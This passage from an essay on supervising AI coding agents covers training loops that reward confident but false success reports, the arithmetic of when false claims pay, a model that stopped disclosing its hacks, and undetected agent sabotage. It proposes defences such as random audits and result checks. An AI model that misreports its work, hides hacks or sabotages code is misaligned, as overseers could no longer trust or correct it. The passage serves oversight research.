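But people supervising AI agents can find time to think more easily than air traffic controllers can, because a code change can wait until morning and an aircraft can't stop in midair. A company can require agents to stop before any step that is hard to reverse, much as German rules require remotely assisted cars to reach a safe state without help. A good check can also be quick, such as testing a charge and an equal refund, which takes about a minute. The improvement in the second round of the programming test suggests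 that people can learn to think of such tests if someone shows them what they missed.

Premise 3 is therefore often false now, though employers could make it true more often by giving up some of the speed of agents.

### Premise 4: errors that depend on what the supervisor checks

Many of an agent's mistakes do not depend on who, if anyone, will review its work, just as a faulty altimeter is wrong by the same amount whether or not anyone compares it with another instrument. For example, the scheduling code that merged back-to-back classes had an ordinary slip in it, "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than."

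Training can change this if it rewards whatever supervisors approve. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired supervisors approve confident reports that are easy to skim, developers train the next model on those approvals, and the new model writes more of them. They present this as a risk but don't show that it happens. The training run in which a Google model stopped mentioning its hacks is evidence that a similar effect can occur when an automatic grader reads the model's reasoning.

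Suppose that an approved report earns an agent 1 point in training, an admitted failure earns nothing, and a supervisor checks 30 percent of success claims and always finds the truth. Without a penalty, an agent that has failed gets 0.7 points on average by claiming success. For honesty to score better, the penalty for a false claim that the supervisor catches must exceed about 2.3 points (0.7 divided by 0.3). No penalty is large enough to discourage false claims about things the supervisor never checks.

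Deliberate errors are even harder to catch. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 percent failed to notice sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitoring system explicitly warned them, 56 percent accepted the malicious code.

Other industries have some experience with errors that adapt to the checks. Power grid operators, for example, can protect some meters from attackers. People supervising agents can similarly keep some checks out of training and choose at random which tasks to examine. If 5 percent of an agent's success claims are false, checking 50 randomly chosen claims against the true results has a 92 percent chance of exposing at least one false claim. Finding one is enough to show that there is a problem, even if the checks miss others.

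Using a second AI system as the checker is a weaker defense. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave two agents the same prompt and had more confidence in the result when they agreed. In online discussions that Park and colleagues analyzed, another developer had one model write a plan and a second criticize it until the two agreed. These methods can catch mistakes that only one model makes, but models that learned from similar text may share a misconception. Like Advani's AI judges, a checker that reads the agent's report may also find it as convincing as a person would. A checker should start from the original request and the environment state, without the agent's closing message. If the answer is a database entry, ordinary software can look it up.

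This is the least secure of the four premises. Lessons from aviation about instrument faults apply to an agent's honest mistakes. Errors that training has shaped are more like spoofed signals or false tracks broadcast by ships.

### Four practices and the evidence for them

Several practices follow for agents that change records someone can look up. They have more support as instructions for building agents than as aids for human supervisors:

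| Practice | Source of the idea | Evidence with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Read the result from the environment | Comparing independent sources | Tested as a help to agents; inferred for human supervisors |
| Show when each fact was last checked | Age labels on weather radar images | Time stamps tested on agents, with small gains; inferred for human supervisors |
| Separate "command sent" from "result confirmed" | The valve light at Three Mile Island | Inferred; ParallelPilot has a partial version, tested only with its other features |
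| Treat silence as unknown | The stalled alarms in Ohio and ships that switch off AIS | Inferred; ParallelPilot flags inactive agents, again tested only with its other features |

**Reading the result from the environment** means that a screen for supervising refunds would automatically show the database entry beside the agent's message. In the clinic booking test by Kadu and colleagues, showing the current value helped the agent far more than a reminder with a link. People also skip links when busy, so the same design should help them, though this is an inference.

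**Showing when each fact was last checked** requires recording when the source was read, even if the agent received a saved copy later. Time stamps alone did little to help the agents that Cheng and colleagues tested, so a supervisor's screen should also mark any fact that has changed since the agent read it.

**Separating "command sent" from "result confirmed"** would give a refund at least three labels: the agent has requested it, the payment system has accepted the request, and the money has reached the customer's account. Only the last means the task is done. ParallelPilot makes part of this distinction. When an agent reports that it has finished, the dashboard prompts the developer to inspect and confirm the work before the next job starts. But a developer can confirm without looking, so the label should change to "result confirmed" only when software has read the result or the developer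 has recorded what they checked.

**Silence should be treated as unknown**, both when an agent stops responding and when its report leaves something out. Developers told Long and colleagues that they sometimes found that an agent they assumed was working had been waiting for an answer. A dashboard should therefore stop showing "running" if nothing has arrived for a set time. Similarly, if an agent is asked to review ten files and describes problems in two, the other eight may be sound or unread. The report should list all ten and use the software's own log to show which ones the agent opened. Participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues valued a summary that showed what the agent had been unable to find. This supports the idea, but the study did not test whether it prevents errors.

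None of these practices would have revealed the refund defect in the programming test, where the code was in plain view and the supervisor needed to think of a test that would expose the defect. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in agents' work to see whether supervisors catch them, as airport security does when it adds images of weapons to X-ray scans. They suggest treating missed errors as a sign that a supervisor needs a break or more training. The second round of the programming test gives some support for telling people what they missed. But managers could also use results from planted errors to punish supervisors, who would then have a reason to look for those errors and neglect others.
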